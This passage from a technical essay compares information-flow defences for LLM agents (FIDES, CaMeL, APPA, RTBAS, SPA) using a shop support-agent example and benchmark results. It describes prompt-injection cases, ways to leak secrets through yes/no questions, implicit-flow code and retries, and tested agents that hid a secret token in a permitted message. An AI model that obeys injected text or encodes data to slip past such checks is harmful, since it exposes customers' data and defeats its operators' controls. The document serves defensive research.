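FIDES takes the second way. Each label has a confidentiality part, which can be a reader set or a simple level, and an integrity part, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything an outsider could have written is untrusted, and so is any mixture of trusted and untrusted data.

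The planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next action, consists of the model and its conversation history. FIDES keeps one label for the planner's whole context, the join of the labels on every message so far. When a tool returns a result, code around the tool labels the fields. If a field has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the value elsewhere and puts a name in its place, such as "#get_customer-result-0.refund_date#" for a date. The model can use that name in a later tool call, and FIDES fills in the value just before the call runs. The context keeps its old label because the model hasn't read the value.

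This resembles the stand-ins of a masking gateway, except that the value keeps its label and the software checks the destination before restoring it.

There are two basic checks. The decision to take an action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. Data can be sent out only through a channel whose readers are all permitted to see it. The second check alone doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits what an injection can achieve.

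When the planner needs to know what a value is, it can inspect the variable, which brings the value into the context and tightens the context's label. It can instead ask a second, isolated model that has no tools. The planner sets the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list, and the software enforces that form. FIDES treats the form as part of the label, because a yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, while free text can carry any amount, including a new injection. A policy can therefore accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email but refuse a free-text answer from the same email.

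In one published run, a user asks the agent to check the reviews of a hotel in Paris and book it if its rating is above 4. Strangers write the reviews, so the reviews stay in a variable. The second model stores a summary of them in another variable and answers whether the rating is above 4. The planner inspects only that answer, which is "true", and makes the reservation.

Short answers are a better defence against injection than against disclosure, because a planner can ask many questions. A customer born in the last hundred years has one of about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and sixteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Zhou and Zhang also object that limiting the format of an answer doesn't give its source the authority to make a decision. A workflow might ask some source whether a draft has approval for external release and accept only "yes" or "no", and that one-bit answer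 would determine whether confidential data leaves the company.

### What the guarantee covers

The FIDES paper proves that a planning loop with these labels and checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that no step copies confidential data into a public place. The formal definition compares two versions of the shop's database, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that agree on every public value but may differ in the confidential ones. If *g* is the combined effect of all the steps the agent took on *d*₁, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also agree on every public value.

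Explicit secrecy does not stop people from inferring confidential information from the agent's choice of steps, or from clues such as timing and message length. If an agent opened a public website only for customers with closed accounts, the site's owner could learn a customer's account status from the visit. A stronger property, noninterference, would rule out the visit, but the designers decided against it because an agent that had read anything confidential could then hardly use a public tool again.

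The proof holds even if the model can be manipulated, which is a major advantage over relying on a prompt or a checking model. It assumes that the labels are right, that the software knows which stored data each tool can read and change, and that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Hosted models generally don't meet that last assumption.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings, with injections planted in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o and no checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. FIDES fell for 21 with its checks off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also fell for none once it had the same labels and checks, so the checks are what stopped the attacks. In tests with OpenAI's o1, the variables helped the agent finish its work despite the checks.

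| Tasks completed with o1, no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, checks on | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The designers report that FIDES with o1 does 16% better than the ordinary agent, a comparison of the second and third rows. FIDES's average task completion rate was about 23 percentage points lower than that of the agent with no checks. In many of the lost banking tasks, the agent must read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the payment, as the policy requires.

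These results show much more about injection than about confidentiality. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added their own, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A shop couldn't label its data this way because it wouldn't know the attacks in advance. The version they tested hid fields because they were untrusted, but never because they were confidential, and it left out the enforced answer formats.

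The policy for email was looser still. It let the agent send data to someone outside the permitted readers as long as no untrusted content had influenced the call, on the assumption that the user must have intended it. That is reasonable if the user asked for the data to be sent. But in AgentRaft's example, the agent emailed an auditor a card number that nobody had asked it to send, with no attacker involved. The same policy would have allowed that email if the transaction file counted as trusted.

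Labels can also reduce how often an agent has to stop and ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents running on o3-mini finished without human help. An ordinary agent without labels finished 24.3%, the same agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. The paper's design, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by taking the policies into account while planning.

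### CaMeL writes the plan first

FIDES lets the planner choose each step after seeing the last result, or at least its name. In CaMeL the planner never reads tool output. It receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes the whole task as a program in Python before any tool runs. For the refund question the program could be two lines:

```
row = get_customer(customer_id)
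send_reply(f"We paid your refund on {row.refund_date}.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line, queries the database and holds the row. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against the shop's policies before each tool call. If the program has to interpret free text, it can pass the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.

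An instruction hidden in the staff note can't add a step, because the planner never receives the note. Injected text can still corrupt a value used in an existing step, such as a recipient's address that the quarantined model extracts from an email. The records of each value's source and readers are meant to catch this.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which suits an assistant that works for its owner, but the shop's agent takes requests from strangers. If a fraudster asks it to email a customer's record to a new address, he is the user and his request shapes the program, so only the check on permitted readers would stop him.

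Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but when there was no attack it completed the task in only 18 of 48 runs. That was the result with both models they tried, and it is about half as many as CaMeL completed with the policies off.

They also sorted the benchmark's 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack by how the attack works. In 97 of them, the attack needs a step that the user's task would never include, such as a payment during a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance normally stops these attacks without any labels. In the other 47, the plan already contains a step that the attacker can misuse, so the policies have to stop the attack.

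Checking reduces task completion in other designs too. *SPA* reports that turning on its information-flow checks cut AgentDojo completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. About half of the runs stopped because a check blocked untrusted tool output from entering a more trusted tool. Garby and colleagues report that a system called TypeGuard fell from 15 of the 21 Slack tasks to 8, and that CaMeL completed 7. TypeGuard's designers found that many of the benchmark's tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow, so some of the loss comes from the tasks and a better planner would not recover it.

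### When the next step depends on the data

Planning first reduces task completion even without policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave 112 industrial maintenance and operations tasks to teams of agents, each running CaMeL with no policies set. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points, so better models seem to handle the constraint better.

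One cause is that the planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a result and work out which part is the date, but CaMeL's planner needs to know the exact format beforehand. The researchers therefore had to add the format to every tool's description, which they consider a small job that a developer does once.

Another cause is harder to remove. If the next step depends on the data, the program must already contain every step the data might call for. Booking a hotel only if its rating exceeds 4 takes one "if". Answering a customer who asks why her refund was late could take a branch for each possible reason, and the real reason may not be among them. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports this problem in a related system, GAAP, which writes its questions for the second model before any results arrive. Some tasks failed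 because the questions didn't fit what the tools returned.

CaMeL's plans get larger in more complex environments. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to operate a desktop computer, where the next click depends on what is on the screen. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs with the policies off, CaMeL's planner got around this by writing a loop with a branch for every tool, so that the file's contents determined which tools ran. This completed the task as the user stated it, but also let an attacker who controlled the file choose the tools.

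With the policies on, the software can refuse payments based on a file. But if the shop's owner wants the agent to pay whatever a bill says, labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. Of 1,296 attempted attacks on Garby and colleagues' own agent, the only two that succeeded were of this kind. CaMeL's original evaluation also had one such success, which its designers consider outside the threats CaMeL addresses.

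### The Agent Framework release

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces it with the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The framework carries labels from one tool call to the next, checks each call and keeps a log. It can block a forbidden call, ask a person to approve it, or just record it. Recording lets a developer see what the rules would block before turning them on.

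The developer still has to supply the facts that the rules depend on. In the shop, that would mean at least these settings.

| What the developer sets | For the shop |
|---|---|
| Label on each data source | Customer rows highly confidential, help pages public |
| Highest confidentiality each outgoing tool accepts | Public for the courier's email, higher for internal tickets |
| Tools that must refuse untrusted content | Paying a refund |
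| Tools that may run after untrusted content | Looking up a customer |
| Model that reads hidden text | One that the shop trusts with the contents |

A single tool call can return items with different labels, so if the tool returns the staff note and the refund date as separate items, the developer can give each its own label.

The release simplifies the research design. Its documentation describes three levels of confidentiality, "public", "private" and "user_identity", the last for personal data and credentials, and it has no reader sets. With only these levels, the shop can't let the courier have the postal address but not the date of birth. Setting the email tool's limit to "public" blocks the address, while raising it to the top level also lets through the date of birth and the payment key. The levels also don't distinguish one customer's row from another's, so a reply tool that may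 send a customer her own data may also send her somebody else's.

Microsoft acknowledges that always applying the strictest label can be too cautious, since one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it. APPA, described in the next section, tries to let agents continue after this happens.

### Wrong and missing labels

Software can apply the rules perfectly and still leak data if a label is wrong. Suppose the shop's developer marks staff notes "private" because only staff read them. If an employee pastes a payment key into a note, any tool that accepts private data is allowed to send the key out. The developer's label was correct for what the column was meant to hold. A scanner could look for keys and tighten the label when it finds one, but the protection would then depend on the scanner.

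Developers can also forget to label a tool. In its release post, Microsoft warns that the framework treats such a tool as trusted and public, and asks users whether the default should be stricter. Microsoft's documentation instead gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That default does fail closed for integrity, because untrusted data can't drive a protected tool, but it fails open for confidentiality, because an unlabelled customer table counts as public and may pass through tools that accept only public data. Another passage says that a tool with no label takes the combined label of its inputs. Developers should test which rule applies in the installed version, and probably set the confidentiality default to "private".

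Some labels are reasonable guesses that turn out wrong. The FIDES tests treated an email's sender and recipients as its only permitted readers, though those people may have shared it more widely. Zhou and Zhang point out that tools also change. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service, its name and arguments may stay the same, and a check that relies on the old description will keep approving it.

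Labels can get lost between agents, even if each agent handles them correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the records and the second had them summarised, and neither planner read them. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third. CaMeL trusts the user's request, and the third agent treated the second as its user. The third planner therefore read the attacker's instruction as part of the request and added the email to the outside address to its program.

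Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data that a planner can't read. The interpreter blocks tool output from entering the instruction channel. They tested it with 949 injected tasks for each of five models.

| Defence | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents did so because labels were lost. GPT-5.5 resisted all of the attacks with no defence, so they weren't very demanding. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies here either, so the test measured whether attackers could take control of the agents, not whether reader labels kept data in.

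Even correct labels can leak through gaps in the tracking. Garby and colleagues describe a weakness in CaMeL's interpreter, based on an example from the 1970s. A program of this shape reveals whether a secret balance is above a threshold:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider", "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, the first "if" sets tmp to False, and the interpreter marks tmp as secret. The body of the second "if" then doesn't run, so rich stays True and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, rich becomes False and nobody gets an email. The interpreter doesn't mark rich as secret in either case, because it updates labels only on the lines it runs. This leak requires the planner to write such a program, and an outsider could hardly arrange that unless he were also the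 agent's user.

Their second example is in the software around the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, and whether the program was blocked can depend on a secret. One blocked attempt leaks little, but CaMeL does not track the software that retries, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues avoid both problems with a small programming language in which every value has a label at every step, and a computer has checked their proof that the labels hold. The proof still depends on the developer to label the sources correctly and keep the checks at the tools that send data out.

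### Labels and the company that runs the model

Labels keep the refund row from the company that runs the model only if the software treats that company as a recipient. The published version of FIDES doesn't do this. It checks only tool calls because its designers regard requests to the model as harmless, though they note that a developer can check every step instead.

Reader sets would make that simple to add. If *h* is the company that hosts the model, the software may send it the context only if *h* ∈ *L*(context). The shop could leave the host off the list for phone numbers and staff notes. FIDES would then have to keep those fields in variables, which the planner could refer to by name without reading their contents. The same check would have to apply to the second model, because its host also receives whatever it reads. For the most sensitive fields, the shop could run a small model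 on its own machines, since choosing a reason from a short list may not require a very capable one.

CaMeL's design does better here. In the two-line program for the refund date, the row goes from the database to the interpreter to the customer, and no model receives any of it. That protection ends when the program passes text to the quarantined model. In the job-applicant test, Peters-Gill and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as both the planner and the quarantined model. The applicants' records therefore went to the company running GPT-5.2 to be summarised, although the planner never received them.

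The gap is easy to miss in Agent Framework because hiding is on by default, but the framework hides only untrusted results, regardless of confidentiality. In Microsoft's example, an injected instruction gets the agent to read a file of secrets from the repository. The file counts as trusted, so its contents enter the main model's context, and the framework intervenes only when the agent tries to post them in a public comment. If the documented default holds, the framework would treat an unlabelled customer row as untrusted and hide it from the main model, but would show the model in full a row that the developer had labelled as trusted and highly confidential.

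## Continuing after sensitive data has been read: APPA

In the refund-row example, the software blocked both the reply to the customer and the email to the courier once the agent had read the row. It would also block messages that use none of the row's data.

Suppose the shop's customer asks when her refund was paid and wants the courier to collect her return on Friday instead of Thursday. The reader lists are unchanged, and the shop again keeps one label for the agent's whole context.

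| Step | Who may read the context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the customer's message | Anyone | Allowed |
| Agent looks up her row | Support staff | Allowed |
| Agent replies with the refund date | Support staff | Refused |
| Agent emails the courier about Friday | Support staff | Refused |
| Agent searches the web for the courier's opening hours | Support staff | Refused |

The email to the courier would contain only what the customer typed, but the software refuses it anyway. Researchers call this problem label creep.

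A developer can get such an agent working again in minutes by labelling the customer table public, exempting the email tool from the check, or setting the framework to record violations without blocking them. Each change lets the courier's email through, but would also let through an email containing the payment key. How often developers do this is unknown, but AWS similarly warns that people end up working around filters that mask too much.

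The agent could also have emailed the courier and searched the web before it opened the customer's row. It had no reason to, because it had not been told that the lookup would block those actions.

### Checking a read before it happens

*Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra for Taint Confinement in LLM Agents* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes APPA, a system that gives the agent this warning. All five researchers work for the company Archestra AI. APPA's software, called the engine, sits between the agent and its tools. It keeps a list of permitted readers and a trust level for the agent's context, and each tool has a declaration of how its output will affect both.

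FIDES labels a result after a tool returns it, whereas APPA works out before the call how it would change the context's list of readers. If *P* is the current list and *D* is the list declared for the tool's output, the list after the call would be *P* ∩ *D*. For the shop's lookup, that is {support staff}.

The engine uses the future list for two checks. It compares the list with the recipients of the call, so a tool that fetches a document and shares it in one step can't share it with anyone who isn't allowed to read it. It also compares the future list with the current one. If the future list is shorter, the engine stops the call before it runs, even though the agent is entitled to the data, and offers ways to proceed.

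| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Accept | The agent agrees to the shorter list, and the call runs |
| Authorize | Somebody with the right authority approves this one call |
| Redispatch | The engine suggests other calls that would meet a missing condition |
| Branch | The engine suggests reading the data in a separate copy of the conversation |

The agent can accept a shorter list without asking anyone, since that only takes permissions away from it, though a careless model can still give up permissions it needs later. The agent can't authorise an exception, because that requires approval from outside the model. The paper proves that if the engine offers neither an approval nor a sequence of other calls, neither exists within the engine's model of the tools, so the agent gains nothing by trying variations.

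### Reading the data in a branch

A branch is a second context, called the child, which the software running the agent creates either at the agent's request or automatically. The child starts with a copy of the conversation so far and the parent's current label. If the child started with a clean label instead, an agent that had already read payroll data could open a branch and email the data from there.

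The child then reads the sensitive data, and only the child's label tightens. Nothing it reads or writes enters the parent's context until it submits a result. If it gives up instead, the parent receives nothing.

The result must fit a format fixed beforehand, such as a single date. Fitting the format doesn't loosen the label, because a manipulated child could still hide sensitive data in the result. If the last four digits of the customer's card are 0412, the child could return them as 4 December. To give the result a looser label, the shop has to register a transformation, which is code that certifies where the value came from. In an example from Kravchenko and colleagues, the code asserts that a returned number is a version number from a named source and contains no leftover text.

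Their confinement theorem describes what the branch does to the parent's label. If *V* is the list of readers for the returned value, the parent's new list is

*P*′ = *P* ∩ *V*

The parent's list stays the same if and only if everyone on it is also allowed to read the returned value. Until the child returns something, nothing it does can change the parent's label, even if an injected instruction controls the child. The proof relies on the fact that each of the child's reads updates only the child's label.

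The theorem takes *V* as given. If the shop's transformation gives the disguised card digits the label of a refund date, the theorem still holds even though the digits get out. The paper therefore lists transformations among the parts a company has to trust.

Abandoning a branch also doesn't undo what the child did. If the child emailed a colleague, which its label allowed, the colleague still has the email after the software discards the child's context. Parent and child therefore write to one shared log. If a rule allows a ticket only when no email has gone out, an email from an abandoned child still blocks the ticket. An email whose outcome the engine couldn't determine doesn't count, so a message that timed out but arrived anyway wouldn't block it.

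### The refund date through a branch

The shop's agent proposes the lookup, and the engine stops it because the context's list would shrink from anyone to support staff. The software opens a child, which runs the query and receives all twelve fields. The child submits the refund date. The shop's transformation compares the date with the refund column in that customer's row. If they match, it gives the date that column's label, {support staff, customer}.

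This list is still narrower than "anyone", so the engine stops the result before it reaches the parent and prompts the parent to accept the shorter list. Before accepting, the parent can email the courier and search the web. It then accepts the list, receives the date and replies to the customer, who is on the list.

All three actions now succeed, though the order matters. If the customer mentions the courier only after hearing about her refund, the engine blocks the email. The shop could avoid this if its transformation labeled a bare refund date as readable by anyone, since a date without a name tells a courier very little. Someone at the shop would have to decide that loosening the label this way was acceptable.

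The published engine treats the reply to the user as a channel with its own recipient, but the paper leaves enforcing that check for later. In one of the researchers' later tests, the agent could reach the user only through a tool that the engine controlled. The shop would need the same setup, or the agent could put the staff note straight into its reply.

The company that runs the model still receives the row when a branch is used, because the child's context goes there too, but it receives fewer copies. A child that makes one lookup and then submits its answer sends the row once, instead of nineteen times as in the earlier example of twenty calls.

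### How APPA performed

Kravchenko and colleagues wrote Bench-Corp, a test that simulates an office with personnel records, invoices, tickets, a public forum and email. They argue that AgentDojo can't show why a branch is useful, because its tasks have a single goal and rarely contain a later, unrelated action that a strict label would block. They also found that AgentDojo's usual attack no longer works on one current model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which ignored it in all 160 runs of the workspace tasks without any defence. Any defence tested with that model on those tasks would therefore appear to stop every attack.

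A revised version of the paper uses 20 scenarios and three models, and adds AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks. The figures below pool all models and both test settings.

| Agent | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks that succeeded | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 89% | 0 of 600 | 71% | 0 of 720 |
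| Same agent with permissive rules | 91% | 197 of 600 | 90% | 264 of 720 |
| FIDES, middleware version | 41% | 190 of 600 | 66% | 104 of 720 |
| FIDES, native version | 41% | 187 of 600 | 47% | 62 of 720 |

On Bench-Corp, APPA stopped every attack, and task completion fell by about two points. This is a very good result, but APPA's designers built the test around its features. Of the original 14 scenarios, three were impossible without a branch, and six depended on distinctions that APPA's labels express directly. The table shows the version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which has no reader lists, and many of its failures come from that gap. The FIDES research design allows reader lists and might have done better.

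AgentThreatBench is the fairer test, and APPA lost 19 points on it. Some of that loss comes from the scoring, because three of the tasks accept only an exact phrase and APPA's answers were often correct but worded differently. The researchers also tested whether each system could distinguish permitted recipients from forbidden ones. APPA withheld all 30 forbidden deliveries and made 24 of the 30 permitted ones. Each of the two FIDES versions withheld all 60 deliveries. The shop would have to distinguish between recipients every day, because each customer may see only her own row.

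When the researchers removed branches and reran Bench-Corp on GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5%. When they kept branches but removed the agent's access to the remedies, it fell to 35%. No attack succeeded in either test, so the labels provide the security, while branches and remedies recover lost work. Weaker models benefit less from branches. In the original test, GPT-4o completed 59% of the tasks with or without them.

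A few attacks succeeded in two of that original test's scenarios. In one, the agent hid a secret token in a message to someone who was allowed to read financial data, and a reader list can't block a permitted message because of its contents. In the other, the agent copied a personnel value into the finance system and read it back. The value returned with the finance label because nobody had declared a condition for writing to that system.

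The paper gives no figures for delay or extra tokens and lists both as future work. The child begins with the same text as the parent, so a model host can reuse earlier work, which should limit the added computation. Enforcing APPA's rules reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 77% to 47% with GPT-4o and from 88% to 67% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The rules blocked only 8 of the 32 tasks GPT-4o no longer completed, and the rest failed because the extra steps interfered with the model's work.

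### Estimating what a call depends on

Label creep comes from assuming that everything in the context influenced the next call. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Before each step, a screener estimates which parts of the context the next call needs. The software combines the labels of those parts, hides from the model everything with a stricter label, and lets the model write the call. The call runs if the combined label satisfies the tool's rules; otherwise, the software asks the user.

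When the shop's agent writes to the courier, the screener should pick out only the customer's message. The software then hides the row, and the email goes out without anyone being asked. For the reply about the refund, the screener should pick the date. The resulting label lets the customer read the reply, and the software hides the staff note because its label is stricter.

The hiding step makes this safer than an ordinary guess. If the screener overlooks the staff note, the model doesn't receive it and so can't leak it. A screening mistake means that the user is asked an unnecessary question or the model lacks something it needs. But the software treats any unlabeled part of the context as public and trusted.

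Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the whole context and lists the relevant parts. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each piece of the input affects a model's output. They calculated the scores with a small open model because providers of commercial models don't release theirs.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the system stopped every attack that violated its rules. One injection got through because it was in text the user had written, which the researchers had labelled as trusted. Under attack, the agent completed less than 1% fewer tasks than an undefended one with the model screener, and 3% fewer with the attention screener. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. Losses were largest on the Slack tasks, since many of them require the agent to act on something it read on an untrusted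 website. The test had no simulated user to ask about doubtful calls, so the software refused them all. A real user could have approved some of those calls, allowing more tasks to be completed.

A second test covered accidental leaks in 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping. The paper appears to swap the definitions of its two error rates, but its discussion makes clear which is which.

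| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary question | Tasks where it should have asked but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data, never ask | 0 | 19 |
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 |
| RTBAS, model screener | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 | 4 |

The last column counts tasks in which the software hid private data that the agent legitimately needed, such as a card number for booking a flight, and carried on without it. It doesn't count leaks.

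On the banking tasks, an ordinary agent took 4.4 seconds and cost 1.5 cents per task, while an agent with the model screener took 9.7 seconds and cost 3.2 cents. The model screener also receives the entire context, including the staff note that the software hides from the agent.

### Planning before reading, over several requests

*SPA* avoids label creep by keeping data away from the model that plans. As in CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs. Software then checks every step against the labels before executing any of them. The email to the courier uses only the customer's request, so the lookup doesn't affect it.

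SPA would handle the refund date less well. It gives a tool's whole output one label, so the date gets the same label as the rest of the row, including the staff note. If the shop's rules don't allow customers to see data with that label, SPA replaces the date in the reply with a redaction marker. To avoid this, the shop would need a lookup tool that returns only the date. SPA is also stricter about other tools. It rejects the entire plan if one call is forbidden, and the planner gets no second attempt. Ruling out a second attempt closes the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retries, but the customer has to ask again.

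SPA's main addition is for agents that keep working for a user over many requests. It stores each result as a value, a label and a description. When a new request arrives, the planner receives only the descriptions and decides from them whether an old result is useful. The value reappears only while the plan runs, with its original label.

To test this, the designers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

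| Version of SPA | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Later requests that found the stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks off, planner reads stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| Checks off, planner reads descriptions | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
| Checks on, planner reads descriptions | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

Hiding the stored values lowered performance by only 3.4 points. The reuse figures exclude cases where the earlier request had stored nothing. Counting those cases as failures lowers the last figure to 73.4%.

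The checks have far greater drawbacks, as they did on the original AgentDojo. The test can't show how much security they add, because attacks almost never succeeded without them. The designers concede that the attack they used does little to plant something in memory for later. APPA would offer the agent another way to proceed after some of these refusals, while SPA ends the request.

### Monday's data in Tuesday's conversation

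In SPA's example of a delayed attack, a user asks the agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account, and the danger is that the agent trusts the invoice more on Tuesday than it should have on Monday. The same user is present on both days, and the attacker wants to change what the agent does.

Data can also leak between users without an attacker. Suppose the shop's agent reads the customer's row on Monday, including her request not to be phoned at home because her husband doesn't know about the purchase. The agent saves a note to its memory about deliveries to that address, including the request and the reason for it. On Tuesday her husband asks about his own order to the same address. The agent loads the note and reveals her purchase when it explains why nobody phoned.

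On both days, the agent opened only the row of the person it was serving, so row-level security would have allowed both lookups. The customer table's rules don't apply to the agent's memory, which is stored outside the table.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines the property that the agent violated as data isolation. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a source and a destination. A tool call that sends information drawn from sources *s* to destinations *s*′ respects data isolation only if

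(*s*, *s*′) ∈ *R* for every source *s* and every destination *s*′

In the shop, the source is Monday's customer and the destination is her husband. That pair isn't in *R*, so the reply is a violation, even though it answers his question and there was no injection attack. The paper's own example is a cooking assistant that stores one user's grocery budget and mentions it to another user in a later session.

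Checking the rule requires software that can trace the source of every piece of information, which in the framework is an ideal that real systems only approximate. According to the paper, most benchmarks also can't detect a leak of this kind because they reset the agent's context between tasks, so an agent that mixes up its users every day could get a perfect score. SPA's extended benchmark keeps the context between requests but resets it between conversations, so it can't detect a leak from one conversation to another either.

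Several of the systems cover part of the problem. APPA's labels and log last for a single run, and Kravchenko and colleagues suggest combining APPA with MemLineage, a system that tracks how stored memories derive from one another across sessions. SPA keeps labels in storage, but its planner also receives records of earlier requests. If the shop kept all its customers' records in one store, the planner could read on Tuesday what another customer had typed on Monday. Information also gets mixed between agents. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to record which event caused which, because a plain message history can't capture flows between agents.

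Keeping labels on memories also brings back label creep. If Monday's note is for support staff only, loading it on Tuesday restricts all of Tuesday's conversation before the husband has asked anything. An agent that loads ten old notes at the start of every session would soon be unable to reply to anyone. The agent could read the notes in a branch, or the shop could give each customer a separate memory. Separate memories are ordinary access control and probably the best first step, but they don't help with what the agent saves as general knowledge, such as a note on how to retry failed refunds, which might well include the payment key.

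### Who may loosen a label

Each of these systems eventually needs a person or code to decide that restricted data may go somewhere its label forbids. Who should decide depends on whose data it is. The customer can agree to let the courier have her address, but she can't give herself permission to read another customer's row or approve the release of the staff note.

RTBAS leaves the decision to the user, which suits a personal assistant whose user owns the data. In the shop, the user might be the fraudster. APPA handles this case by not letting a user approve the release of restricted data in a reply to himself. Other approvals come from registered authorities, each with a limited mandate, and a company can require two people to approve the same call.

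An APPA approval covers only one exact call. The approver sees the engine's own rendering of that call, so a manipulated model can't pass off an email to an outsider as a routine update. The call runs at the moment of approval, so nobody can alter it in between. The context's label stays as strict as before, so a fraudster can't use one approved email to get a second one through.

The drawback is that the shop has to approve the same kind of harmless email again tomorrow. Zhong and colleagues argue for asking only when necessary, because constant requests make people approve things without thinking or give up on the agent. This is plausible, and Supabase expects the same of its users, but the paper includes no tests with people. In APPA's original test, models used a remedy 32 to 50 times in each set of 42 runs, or about once per task. The paper doesn't separate approvals from cases where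 the agent accepted a shorter list, so it doesn't show how many requests a person would face. It lists approval fatigue as a subject for further research.

Registered transformations reduce the number of requests, because the shop decides once that its code may release refund dates and never has to approve one again. A mistake in that code would repeat in every conversation without anyone checking. The risk seems worth taking for a single date that a program can compare with a database column. A staff note has no such column, so somebody would have to read it before releasing it.
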